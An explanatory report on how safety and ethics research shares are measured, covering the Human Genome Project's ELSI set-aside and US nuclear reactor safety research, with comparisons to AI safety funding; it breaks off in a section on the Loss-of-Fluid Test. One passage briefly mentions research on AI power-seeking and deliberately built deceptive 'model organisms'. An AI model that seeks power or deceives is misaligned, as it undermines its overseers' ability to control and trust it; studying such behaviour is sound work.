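# Safety and ethics research shares in other technology programs, and what they suggest for AI

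## What is a safety research share, and why compare AI with other programs?

Large technology programs spend most of their money on making a technology work. They spend a smaller part on studying how the technology could injure people and how it may affect law, medicine and everyday life. The safety share is spending on this safety or ethics research divided by a stated total, for a stated year. For example, a funding agency that spends 4 million dollars of its 200 million dollar research budget on studying hazards has a safety share of 2 percent that year.

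Calculating a safety research share requires deciding which projects count as safety and what total to divide by. Either decision can change the share severalfold, even if spending stays the same. A share therefore means very little without its numerator, denominator and year.

### What counts as safety spending

Three kinds of spending appear in the numerator: ELSI research, hazard research and compliance spending.

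Dolan, Lee and Cho describe ELSI as the field concerned with the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics and genomics. The Human Genome Project was the first program to fund research under that name. The U.S. Department of Energy's *HGP Research Area* lists the project's ELSI goals for 1998 to 2003. They include studying how racial, ethnic and socioeconomic factors affect people's use and understanding of genetic information, what issues arise when genetic technologies enter healthcare, and how new genetic knowledge interacts with philosophical and theological views. The value of this research lies in better rules and better decisions about use, since it doesn't make a laboratory or a genetic test physically safer.

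Hazard research is technical work on how a technology can cause harm and how to prevent it. For example, engineers overheat reactor fuel in a test rig to see how it fails, and toxicologists expose lung cells to a new material. In nanotechnology, it is usually called environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. Under the US government's definition, an EHS project's "primary purpose" must be to understand and address the risks that the technology poses, but agencies applied this definition loosely. *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that about a fifth of the money reported as EHS research did not belong in that category. Many of the misclassified projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards, rather than studying the safety of nanotechnology itself.

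Compliance spending pays for the tests, safeguards and paperwork that a regulator requires. It typically produces a safety case, a documented argument that a design keeps risk below a limit. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists aviation, medical devices and defence software as fields where developers must make one, and *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) adds nuclear plants and cars. A safety case can take a lot of engineering work and still produce little new knowledge.

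The *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to collecting statistics on research and development from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, sets the standard rule for separating research from other work. To count as research, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. The manual excludes routine tests, even when research staff carry them out, and routine compliance with inspections, standards and regulations. For example, a routine autopsy to find the cause of a death is medical care, while a special investigation of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is research.

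Medicines are hard to classify under this rule. A company must test a drug on volunteers before it may sell it, so trials are compliance spending in the ordinary sense. By convention, though, the OECD counts the first three phases of clinical trials as research, and counts the fourth phase, which follows approval, only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance. Trials also test whether the drug works, not just whether it is safe. An analyst could therefore defend classifying the same trial spending as research, compliance or ordinary product development.

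### What to divide by

The narrowest denominator in common use is a research budget, and some shares are based on only part of it. Many funding agencies run their own laboratories, and the money they give to outside researchers is called the extramural budget. Congress requires the US genome institute to set aside at least 5 percent of its extramural budget, rather than its whole budget, for ELSI research, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

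A wider denominator is the cost of the whole program, including construction and operation, which in some technologies is far larger than the research budget. An OECD manual gives the example of the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, which may consist almost entirely of existing technology and sell electricity while engineers learn from it. Only the extra cost due to the station's experimental nature counts as research, so most of the spending on concrete and steel is included only in the program's total. According to the manual, organisations involved in defence, aerospace and other large-scale projects often cannot separate research from other costs in their own accounts.

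The widest of the three is an industry's total spending, including manufacturing and sales. Researchers sometimes fall back on it because companies publish total costs more readily than research costs. Almost any research effort looks very small as a share of that total.

A share also requires the spending in the numerator to be part of the budget in the denominator. Compliance spending comes mostly from construction and operating budgets, so dividing it by a research budget does not give a share. The resulting ratio may be useful for some purposes, but it could exceed 100 percent.

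### One program, four shares

A hypothetical program shows how much the choices matter. In one year it spends 500 million dollars, with 100 million going to research and 400 million to construction and operation. The research budget includes 5 million for ELSI research and 10 million for hazard research. The construction and operation budget includes 30 million for compliance.

| Numerator | Denominator | Safety share |
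|---|---|---|
| ELSI research: 5 million | Research budget: 100 million | 5 percent |
| ELSI and hazard research: 15 million | Research budget: 100 million | 15 percent |
| ELSI and hazard research: 15 million | Whole program: 500 million | 3 percent |
| ELSI and hazard research plus compliance: 45 million | Whole program: 500 million | 9 percent |

All four figures are correct. A critic of the program would probably quote 3 percent, while its director would probably quote 15 percent. If the program belongs to an industry that spends 3 billion dollars a year, the same 15 million dollars of research is half a percent of the industry's spending.

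The choice of year can distort a safety research share as much as the choice of definitions. Suppose construction ends, and the program now spends 100 million a year on operation instead of 400 million on building and operation together. Research spending stays the same, including the 15 million for safety. Safety research rises from 3 percent of the whole program to 7.5 percent, though nobody is doing more of it.

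Safety research shares are most likely to mislead when compared across programs, because they can measure different things. If one figure is research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) as a share of a research budget, and another is hazard research as a share of total cost, the two may differ widely even if both programs divide their money in the same way.

### Who decides the share

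A share can come about in three ways, and the same percentage means something different in each.

A set-aside is a fixed share of a budget that a law or a program's own rule reserves for one purpose. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (2009) recounts that the genome share began this way, when James Watson announced it in reply to a reporter's question. A set-aside protects the money from managers who would rather spend it on the main work. It also ties the money to the size of the budget, so if the program's budget doubles, funding for safety research doubles too, whether or not there are more hazards to study.

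More often, the share results from yearly budget decisions. A legislature appropriates money, agencies divide it among projects, and somebody adds up the safety projects afterwards. The US nanotechnology initiative worked like this. As GAO explains, it had no money of its own and could not dictate research to the participating agencies, each of which funded its own agenda. The resulting percentage is the total of many separate choices, so it doesn't show how much safety research anyone thought the technology needed.

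When a regulator drives safety spending, it usually sets a standard and leaves the cost to the company. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* notes that some risk assessment methods in nuclear power use mathematical models of how design choices affect risk, with numerical limits that regulators set. What a company spends to meet the limit depends on how dangerous the original design was and how much work it takes to prove that the design complies. A high share may therefore reflect great care, a hazardous product or slow paperwork, and readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

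### The AI side of the comparison

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) sorts this work into categories. One covers whether AI systems tend to seek power and how to inhibit that tendency. Another covers "model organisms", where researchers deliberately create a simple case of a deceptive AI system and check whether their safety techniques work on it. Most of this work is hazard research. Studies of AI's effects on employment, privacy or the courts are closer to ELSI research.

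Delaney and Guest looked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are frontier developers, or companies that train the most capable general AI models. They measured published research, which is very different from measuring spending. They also point out that companies may have good reasons to keep some safety work unpublished, such as to avoid helping people get around a safeguard.

Compute is the computing capacity used to train, study and run AI models. It consists of specialised chips in large data centres. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to control the supply of those chips much as governments control the material for nuclear weapons. Compute also raises the power-station problem for measuring shares, because a data centre may be used to train an experimental model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. On the OECD's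 reasoning, only the experimental use is research, but an outsider can seldom see how a company splits the two.

The numerator is just as hard to define. The OECD doesn't count routine debugging or standard security checks as software research. By analogy, inventing a new test for dangerous abilities in a model would count as research, but running an established test on each new model would not. *We have no science of safe AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also criticizes "safety-washing", the practice of presenting improvements in what a model can do as progress in safety. This criticism is similar to the nanotechnology auditors' finding, but it also raises suspicion about motives.

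### Why people look to the past

People usually compare AI with other programs because the stakes seem alike. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) groups AI with nuclear power, aviation and risky life-science research because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people in a short time. It held in early 2025 that AI systems did not yet pose threats of that size but soon would if their abilities kept growing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the more practical case that AI developers could borrow audits, backup defences and safety margins from biosafety and nuclear safety. Habit also plays a part, since Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, chose to study nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already invoking them.

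Some of the comparisons are directly about money. Allen (2019), in *There's a reason we don't know much about AI*, called the genome project's program on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) a good precedent for studying new technologies. Real World Data Science's *An AI for humanity* (2023) called for a public AI project modeled on the genome project, including its ethics program. The Centre for Future Generations claims that spending on safety often exceeds spending on performance in medicines and nuclear power, while AI safety gets a fraction of what goes into capability. Others have proposed a specific share, such as one third of AI budgets. *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), however, treated the genome program as a warning, because many observers thought its ELSI research had changed neither policy nor the science. It recommended building ethics and safety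 work into technical projects.

The figures for comparison come from six programs and industries. The Human Genome Project was the publicly funded effort to map and sequence human DNA. Nuclear power grew out of the wartime bomb project, under a US government monopoly that Congress loosened in 1954 to encourage private companies (*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, Issues in Science and Technology). Biotechnology took off in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different sources, which worried its inventors enough that they called for a pause in their own experiments. Nanotechnology is the control of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Medicines and aviation are both heavily regulated industries. Companies must test medicines on people before selling them, and a failure in flight can kill everyone on board.

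If the shares are measured in the same way, comparing them can show whether AI's share is unusual, for example lower than in most earlier programs or in programs with similar hazards. If it is, it would be fair to ask frontier developers and governments to explain the difference. The comparison would not show that AI's share is wrong, because the earlier programs may have spent too little or spent it badly, and AI's safety problems may cost more or less to solve.

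Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI, defends such comparisons against the complaint that the technologies differ too much. She argues that history can supply concepts, warnings and bolder ideas without the close similarity that copying a policy would require. The defence is a good one, but it does little to justify applying one program's percentage to another, because that is about as direct a form of copying as possible.

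Showing that a share is wrong requires a different argument, based on the danger and what the money could do about it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* gives an example. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that value could justify spending 5 percent of national output every year. The result depends on contestable estimates of the risk and of how effective the spending would be, but not on any earlier program's safety share.

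## How much did the Human Genome Project give to ethics research, and what did it achieve?

Nobody seems to have estimated the risks of genetics before deciding what share of the Human Genome Project's money should go to ethics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first gave about 3 percent of its genome center's budget, then raised this to 5 percent in 1991. The US Department of Energy, its partner in the project, gave 3 percent. By the end of fiscal 1999, the two agencies had spent about 76 million dollars on research into ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). The money created an academic field and changed how geneticists recruit volunteers, reuse their tissue and offer some tests. Supporters also credit it with changing American law, but the evidence for that is weaker.

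### How the figure arose

James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, took charge of NIH's part of the project in 1988. At a press conference that September, he promised "considerable emphasis" on ethics and brought up the misuse of genetics in Germany before the war. Days later, in reply to a reporter, he committed a share of the budget to ethics. *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of ‘embedded ELSI’* (Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024) puts his offer at up to 3 percent, while *Self-Critical Federal Science?* puts it at 3 to 5 percent. NIH had not discussed or agreed to the idea, and Watson later had to defend it to officials there.

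Earlier ethical concerns and the project's fragile political support help explain the offer. In 1988 the bioethicist Thomas Murray had told a congressional hearing, with Watson present, that the project's ethical, legal and social problems deserved as much energy as its scientific ones. Two official planning studies had raised similar concerns. Boyer and McEwen, who both directed the ELSI program from the 1990s, write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that somebody clearly had to deal with those concerns before Congress paid out billions of dollars. Cook-Deegan, in *The Human Genome Project*, describes how fragile the political support was. No patient group was campaigning for the project, many biologists opposed it, and public fears about genetic information could have turned opinion against it.

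The Department of Energy, which had come to genetics through its research on low-level radiation, at first set aside nothing for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), as one of its officials admitted to a Senate subcommittee in 1989. Senator Al Gore replied that a set-aside would show whether the department deserved to be taken seriously, and he asked for "a comparable commitment of money" to NIH's (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022, *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*). The department settled on 3 percent. Congress wrote NIH's share into law in June 1993 through the NIH Revitalization Act, which required the genome center to spend "not less than 5 percent" on the project's ethical and legal issues, including patents.

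None of these decisions appears to have been based on a risk estimate. Dolan and colleagues, Karabin and colleagues, and Boyer and McEwen all describe the history in some detail, but none mentions calculating possible harm or estimating the cost of the studies the project would need. The order of events also makes such calculations unlikely. Watson named his percentage in the autumn of 1988. NIH formed a working group on ethics in January 1989 and invited the first research proposals that March, when it was still asking applicants what the concerns were and which questions needed attention. A list of nine research topics followed in 1990, more than a year after Watson named the percentage.

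The later decisions built on Watson's number. Gore wanted the Department of Energy to match NIH, and the 1993 Act made NIH's existing level permanent. Dolan and colleagues report that NIH had planned from the start to go from 3 to 5 percent within three years, but give no reason for stopping at 5.

### What the money came to

NIH's genome center, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997, put 1.57 million dollars into ELSI research in fiscal 1990. That was 2.8 percent of the center's grants, training awards and contracts for the year, which add up to 56.7 million dollars in NHGRI's *Funding History*. By 1994 the ELSI program had spent almost 20 million dollars. Assuming all of that came from NIH, it was about 4.5 percent of the center's grants and contracts if the figure covers spending through fiscal 1994, or just under 6 percent if it stops at fiscal 1993.

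An advisory group calculated in February 2000 that NIH had spent more than $58 million on ELSI by the end of fiscal 1999, and Energy $18.2 million. Energy's spending, at 3 percent of its genome budget, implies a budget of roughly $600 million over the period. Energy closed its ELSI program once the first human genome sequence was complete, but NHGRI continued its own. NHGRI's set-aside reached $18.9 million in 2016 and $23.5 million in 2023, fifteen times the 1990 amount before adjusting for inflation. The higher percentage set aside accounts for less than a doubling of the 1990 amount, and the rest of the increase came from growth in the genome budget.

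The 5 percent applies only to the extramural budget. NHGRI also spends money on administration and on its own laboratories, which it says received about a fifth of its budget in the 2000s. The table also shows ELSI research as a share of the whole budget. The ELSI and extramural figures come from Dolan and colleagues. The whole-institute budgets come from NHGRI for 2018 and from NHGRI (2020) for 2019 and 2020.

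| Fiscal year | ELSI research | Extramural research budget | Share of extramural budget | Whole institute budget | Share of whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 million | 391 million | 5.4 percent | 557 million | 3.8 percent |
| 2019 | 21 million | 405 million | 5.2 percent | 575 million | 3.6 percent |
| 2020 | 22 million | 430 million | 5.1 percent | 604 million | 3.6 percent |

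In 2021 the extramural share was 5.3 percent, or $23 million of $437 million. The ELSI figures are rounded to the nearest million, so the last decimal place in each share is approximate.

The lower share is the one to compare with programs whose shares are based on their whole budgets. Which budget is used could also matter legally. Dolan and colleagues describe the 1993 minimum as 5 percent of the center's budget, while ELSIhub describes it as 5 percent of the extramural budget, which is how NHGRI applies it. If the minimum applied to the whole budget, NHGRI would have fallen 7 to 8 million dollars short in each of the three years.

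Most of the money goes to projects that researchers propose themselves. In 2023 these received 60 percent of the set-aside, according to ELSIhub, and training grants that researchers applied for received another 11 percent. Work that NHGRI commissioned, including its research centers and a national conference, received 22 percent. Another 3 percent, or $0.7 million, went to "embedded" research, in which ethicists or social scientists join a larger genetics study. That figure probably understates how common such work is, since the larger study's budget can also cover the ethicists' work.

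### Copies in other countries

Several countries set up similar programs, often called ELSA, for ethical, legal and social aspects. Dolan and colleagues report what share of genomics funding two of them received. In 2001 the Dutch government put 189 million euros into genomics research and set aside 4 percent, or about 7.6 million euros, to study its ethical, social, economic, psychological and legal aspects. In 2004 the Netherlands Genomics Initiative, which ran the country's genomics program, raised this to 5 percent of its budget. The money went partly to projects that researchers proposed and partly to a Centre for Society and Genomics, which housed about 50 projects.

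Norway extended the idea beyond genetics. In 2022 its national biotechnology and nanotechnology programs were giving 2 to 5 percent of their funding to ELSA research. Canada, the European Union and South Korea also funded such research, but Dolan and colleagues don't report what share of funding it received.

The Dutch 4 percent was a share of the entire genomics allocation, so it is more comparable to NHGRI's 3.6 to 3.8 percent than to its 5 percent. The countries' similar percentages are poor evidence that any of them found the right amount, because the Dutch and Norwegian programs began after the American one was well known, and they probably used its percentage as a guide.

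### The program in 2025 and 2026

The ELSI program at NHGRI was still inviting applications in 2026. But the institute had lost its communications staff, could not update its website, and did not know whether it would keep one, according to its *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). The working group, a panel of outside advisers, suggested instead reaching researchers through professional societies' mailing lists and publishing the program's research priorities in journals.

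The advisers also asked whether anyone would appoint new members to NIH's advisory councils, and they discussed helping trainees find jobs that did not depend on federal money. They wanted NIH to define its terms so that researchers could follow the administration's priorities. Their example was work on health disparities, which universities were handling in very different ways without clear guidance. Finally, they thought it "imperative" for NHGRI to tell researchers that it valued ELSI research and still had money for it, which suggests that researchers were unsure of this.

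NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026), a plan that went to the institute's council in May, proposed only minor wording changes to the three existing calls for research proposals. The calls would still cover exploratory projects of one to three years and larger projects of up to five. On June 3, NHGRI (2026) posted an official forecast of a new ELSI call.

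A change in how NHGRI pays its grants may matter more. NIH's *Inside Extramural* (2026) explained that in fiscal 2025 and 2026 the institute had increasingly committed a grant's full budget at the start instead of releasing it year by year, which helped it manage with fewer grants staff. If NHGRI pays ELSI grants this way, the same annual budget will start fewer projects, and a share calculated for one year would include money that researchers will spend over several.

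Neither the advisers' report nor the renewal plan gives a spending total, so they can't settle whether the program kept its 5 percent.

### What the research achieved

The results are easiest to judge where the program paid for particular studies that were later used. Testing for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease, is the best example. Researchers identified a gene linked to the disease in 1989, and doctors then had to decide whether to offer a test to people who might carry it without being ill. Carriers would mostly use the result in decisions about having children, which drew the test into the politics of abortion. Karabin and colleagues report that other NIH institutes failed to fund studies of the question, and that the ELSI program provided part of the money in 1991.

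Seven research groups took part. According to Boyer and McEwen, the groups' results went to an NIH conference in 1997, and the professional colleges of obstetricians and medical geneticists turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines. Other institutes had passed up the chance to fund the work, so without the set-aside it would probably have happened later or not at all. The program used the same method in 1994 for tests that predict the risk of breast, ovarian and colon cancer. Boyer and McEwen judge that the resulting recommendations strongly influenced later guidelines.

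ELSI staff also changed the genome project itself. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the first sequence would come from one person. The scientists weren't very concerned, because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI scholars pointed out that someone might still identify the donor, and that the sequence could then expose the donor and their relatives to discrimination. Staff at the two agencies responded with a procedure for recruiting more donors and obtaining their consent properly, and issued guidance on it in 1996. Boyer and McEwen call this the first time the program's ethics expertise contributed directly to the daily work of genome researchers.

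The rules on stored tissue took longer to change. In the early 1990s researchers could use old blood and tissue samples without asking the donors, as long as the samples had no names attached. Scholars with ELSI grants questioned this practice, and in 1995 some of them joined other specialists in recommending that researchers either go back to donors for consent or obtain a formal waiver. Many scientists objected to the cost and delay, but the recommendations became the basis for many of today's consent procedures. The same reasoning influenced NIH's 2014 policy on sharing genetic data.

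Boyer and McEwen give ELSI research only part of the credit for this change. They think attitudes shifted largely because it became easy to identify people from supposedly anonymous DNA. A later ELSI-funded study may also have helped by showing that most donors are happy for researchers to reuse their samples but would like to be asked. On this account, the ELSI scholars had the right answer early, but it took a change in technology to persuade many of their colleagues.

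Some of the research discouraged the use of a genetic test. Hereditary hemochromatosis, a condition in which the body stores too much iron, seemed ideal for mass screening because it has a simple and fairly effective treatment. NIH ran a $30 million study from 2000 to 2006, with ELSI researchers on the team. The findings led to recommendations against screening the general population, because the health benefits were uncertain and there were unresolved concerns about cost, insurance and the psychological effect of the results. Karabin and colleagues, who criticize the program in other respects, accept that the ELSI work helped shape these recommendations.

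The legal results are better known but harder to establish. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts how American employers and health insurers may use genetic information. According to ELSIhub, ELSI scholarship "contributed momentum" to the law. Boyer and McEwen call the early work on discrimination a foundation for it, and Dolan and colleagues list it among the policy outcomes that ELSI research produced. The evidence supports ELSIhub's cautious wording better than the two stronger claims. Research on discrimination had been under way for well over a decade when the law passed, but none of these accounts links a provision of the law to a particular study or includes an analysis of what Congress would have done without the program.

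ELSI's connection to an earlier law is clearer. In the early 1990s an ELSI task force on genetic information and insurance sent its recommendations to the White House group that was planning health care reform. The recommendations went into the 1993 reform bill, which failed. In 1996 Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which says that a genetic test showing a risk of future disease does not count as a pre-existing condition. That provision can't be credited to the task force, but the task force had given recommendations on the same problem to the people drafting legislation.

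The other famous example is the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling against Myriad Genetics, a company that held patents on human genes. The court decided that nobody can patent genes as they occur in nature, which overturned a widely accepted practice. Dolan and colleagues explain that ELSI findings informed a report by a federal advisory committee on genetics, and that the report became part of the evidence in the case. This documents a link between ELSI research and the case, but it does not show how much the report influenced the judges, who also had the parties' legal arguments to weigh.

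The Myriad case also shows how slowly the program could work. Congress had singled out patents in the 1993 Act, and the program funded some early research on them. But Boyer and McEwen admit that it had no major influence on patent policy until a research center at Duke University brought together enough people who understood the science, the law and the economics. That center was part of a scheme that NHGRI began only in 2004.

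Much of the praise for the program comes from people connected with it. Boyer and McEwen helped run it, and NHGRI pays for ELSIhub. Dolan works at the Center for ELSI Resources and Analysis, which NHGRI has funded since 2019. Two of her co-authors on the 2022 paper also worked on the more critical history by Karabin and colleagues. The claims may still be true, and insiders know the history best. But none of these authors compares genetics with a similar field that had no set-aside, the obvious way to find out what difference the money made.

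Watson and the program's first director, Eric Juengst, had presented the set-aside in 1992 as a test of what they called the "ELSI hypothesis", that funding ethics and social research alongside the science would lead to better policy. Karabin and colleagues point out that nobody had settled how to measure the outcome. In the most recent review, which NHGRI's advisers discussed in September 2025, staff classified more than 600 projects spanning 35 years by topic, population and method. The classification will help to find gaps in the research, but it can't show what the projects accomplished.

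The growth of ELSI research is easier to attribute to the funding. According to Dolan and colleagues, there was almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology before the program began, and NHGRI has been a main source of support for ELSI scholars ever since. Those scholars have written thousands of articles and books. The program's critics have never agreed on what it was for, and whether this output counts as success depends on one's view of that purpose.

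### Objections to the program

Some genome scientists thought the ethics money should have gone to science, and there were jokes about a "welfare program" for bioethicists. Other critics thought the money bought the cooperation of people who ought to have been criticizing the project.

The second complaint concerned NIH paying for research on its own work. The biologist Ruth Hubbard and her co-author Elijah Wald noticed that the program's first list of issues left out the most awkward one, whether the genome project deserved so much money given the other uses for it. Juengst defended the arrangement as an "un-commission". Any American scholar could compete for a grant, and the researchers stayed close enough to the science to keep up with it. A government commission would have been less open to scholars and further from the science.

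The evidence partly supports both sides. In the HapMap project, which compared genetic variation between populations, ELSI experts insisted that researchers consult each community before collecting samples. The consultations slowed the project and frustrated some of its scientists, so the ELSI experts did more than make the research easier. But they had a say only in how the project went ahead, not in whether it should. In the hemochromatosis study, NIH fixed the ELSI researchers' questions, methods and timetable in advance. The questions covered people who had been screened and left out those who had refused, who might have had the strongest objections.

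The worst dispute over independence came in the mid-1990s, after Francis Collins had taken over from Watson in 1993. The ELSI working group, the panel of experts that advised both agencies, wanted to publish a statement against *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book that claimed to find racial differences in IQ scores. It also wanted to study the social implications of behavioral genetics. Collins and his staff argued that the genome project had nothing to do with race or behavior. They delayed the statement and vetoed an anthology the group had planned.

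Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the group, resigned in February 1996. She complained that NIH had interfered with the group's budget and public positions, and that Collins had "begun to stack" its membership by adding a genome scientist whom the group had not chosen. She also recalled a funding round in which all but one of the ELSI projects concerned two genes that Collins's own team was studying. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said it needed "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

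Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside review. The reviewers reported in December 1996 that the group's mandate was too broad for one body. They recommended that a new committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services take over policy, leaving NIH with a smaller group to oversee research grants. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the working group no longer existed.

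Boyer and McEwen describe the review as part of routine five-year planning. Karabin and colleagues see it as the point at which the program lost most of its ability to recommend policy. Dolan and colleagues present both interpretations and let the reader judge Collins's motives. They also point out that the policy work continued in other committees. The Myriad case supports this point, since the advisory committee whose report reached the court was one of these successors. However, few of the successors were truly independent of NIH's priorities. The 5 percent floor protected the program's funding throughout the dispute, but not the people who had been guiding it.

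The sociologist Troy Duster, who stood in as chair after Andrews left, called a split of 95 percent for mapping and sequencing and 5 percent for social consequences "particularly absurd", and asked, "What about 50:50?" He worried that genetic tests would arrive long before treatments for the diseases they detected.

In fiscal 1996 the genome center spent about $119 million on research grants, research centers and training. Half of that would have been nearly $60 million, about as much as NIH spent on ELSI research in all of the 1990s. The field had barely existed six years earlier and probably could not have used so much money well. Duster's reasoning was still better than his number, because he at least tied the share to a specific problem, which Watson had not done.

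More recent criticism suggests that even 5 percent may distort the study of ethics. Fabi and Goldberg, quoted by Dolan and colleagues, argue that funders' preference for genetics and other new technologies draws bioethicists away from subjects that matter more to people of color. A larger set-aside for genetics would presumably draw away more bioethicists.

People inside and outside the project described the ELSI money as an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson was willing to pay so that the science could go ahead. His earlier views make this motive believable. In 1979 he blamed public fears about recombinant DNA on "misguided egalitarianism" and worried that they would lead to needless regulation. Andrews later reported him saying that he had wanted an ethics group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", with the former child star Shirley Temple Black as its head.

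The remark may well have been a joke, and the person who reported it had fallen out with the program's managers. Other people who knew Watson thought his concern was sincere. The cystic fibrosis studies were equally useful whatever his motive. If he funded ethics research to win political support, that would help explain the percentage. He would have needed a sum large enough to reassure Congress but small enough for scientists to tolerate, and neither requirement has much to do with the dangers of genetics.

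The most persistent objection is that the program had little effect on policy. In 1992 a House committee complained that the program mainly supported academic research, and proposed using part of the grant money for an independent advisory commission. In 1993 a reporter for *Science* wrote that critics were wondering what the program had to show for four years and $20 million. NHGRI's advisers conceded in 2005 that a grant program inside a federal agency was "statutorily not capable" of presenting policy recommendations effectively.

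Defenders answer that no one should expect each study to change a law. Wylie Burke and colleagues reached this conclusion after working in the research centers that NHGRI set up in 2004, partly to bring ELSI findings to policymakers. Boyer and McEwen add that some of the work critics dismissed as too speculative has become the most influential. Studies of inherited genetic changes, which seemed fanciful to some people in the 1990s, now inform the debate over CRISPR, a gene-editing tool.

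That is a reasonable defence of a research program, but the ELSI program also had policy aims. Boyer and McEwen themselves record that the "development of policy options" was among its first stated goals. Dolan and colleagues want NHGRI to decide who is responsible for turning the research into policy. NHGRI could then either stop asking academics to do this or train and support those who are suited to it.

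## How much of nuclear power research went to reactor safety?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, spent 48 percent of its budget on research in fiscal 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Research makes up about 6 percent of the budget it has requested from Congress for fiscal 2027. Most of the research money pays for studies of hazards, such as how fuel fails or how fires spread through a plant.

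These are shares of a regulator's budget, so they don't show how much of all nuclear research went to safety. Calculating that would require a figure for total government and company spending on reactor development, which the NRC's budgets don't contain. The regulator's share can be measured fairly well from 1979 onward. The evidence from before 1975, when the main decisions about reactor development were made, is better for judging priorities than for calculating percentages.

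### One agency for promotion and safety

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both developed nuclear power and regulated it. It paid for new reactor designs, judged whether private companies' reactors were safe, and set the budget for safety research. Safety research on existing reactors therefore had to compete with the development of new ones for funding.

In 1967 the AEC gave its highest priority in civilian reactor development to the liquid-metal fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses by turning ordinary uranium into plutonium. Planners worried that uranium would run short if demand for electricity kept growing. A typical water-cooled reactor burned only about 1 percent of its uranium, according to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory. President Nixon added his support for the breeder in 1971.

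Rofer (2015) argues in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* that Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, made several strategic mistakes in refocusing the civilian program on this single goal. She is not a detached observer, since she worked in the reactor division at Los Alamos when it was suddenly dissolved, but the Idaho National Laboratory account describes the same priorities. Utilities ordered a hundred nuclear plants between 1965 and 1970, all of them water-cooled, and Shaw and his colleagues felt that responsibility had passed to industry.

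The AEC had to license water reactors, so it needed evidence about how a large one would behave in an accident. It needed some of that evidence from people who were not selling reactors. This complicated the natural view that, if water reactors belonged to industry, industry should also pay to solve their remaining problems.

A safety share for this period would be the AEC's yearly spending on water-reactor safety divided by its yearly spending on reactor development, including the breeder. The NRC's later budgets don't give either number. Its 48 percent isn't a valid estimate for this period either, because the NRC's denominator, unlike the AEC's, excludes the cost of developing reactors.

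### The dispute over emergency core cooling

The AEC's lack of evidence became a public problem in the early 1970s, in a dispute over what happens when a reactor loses its cooling water.

In a water-cooled reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, much of it as steam. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and gives off heat, at first several percent of the reactor's full power. Without water, the fuel soon becomes very hot. Its metal cladding then reacts with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat, and eventually the core melts. The emergency core cooling system is meant to prevent this by forcing new water into the reactor.

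Reactors were quickly getting larger in the 1960s, and the larger the core, the harder it was to assume that the containment building would hold if the core melted. Safety came to depend heavily on the emergency system. Nobody had tried one in a real reactor accident, so the AEC and the manufacturers relied on computer models and on experiments with separate parts of the process.

In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho ran tests on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor cooling system. Most of the emergency water never reached the model core because escaping steam carried it around the vessel and out through the break. The AEC replied that the model was too small and too unlike a power reactor to show that real systems would fail. This was reasonable, but it also meant that the tests could not show that real systems would work.

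The AEC issued interim safety criteria in 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged them, and the AEC held public hearings from early 1972 into 1973. Some of the most damaging testimony came from researchers in the government's own laboratories, who doubted that the computer models were good enough. At the end of 1973, the AEC lowered the maximum permitted cladding temperature from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and required companies to use cautious assumptions in their calculations. The new rule did not close the reactors that were already running.

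Both sides could defend their positions because no one had yet run the decisive experiment. More money for safety research might have made it happen sooner, though money was not the only cause of delay. The larger mistake was that utilities had ordered dozens of big reactors before anyone had tested, in a working reactor, the system meant to keep their cores from melting.

### What the Loss-of-Fluid Test was for

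The government had planned such an experiment since the early 1960s. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility, or LOFT, was a small but complete pressurized-water reactor in Idaho, built so that engineers could drain its cooling water. The first plan was to let the core melt once and study the radioactive material that escaped. As attention moved to emergency cooling, the AEC decided that engineers would instead simulate a broken pipe, turn on the emergency system and check whether it cooled the fuel.

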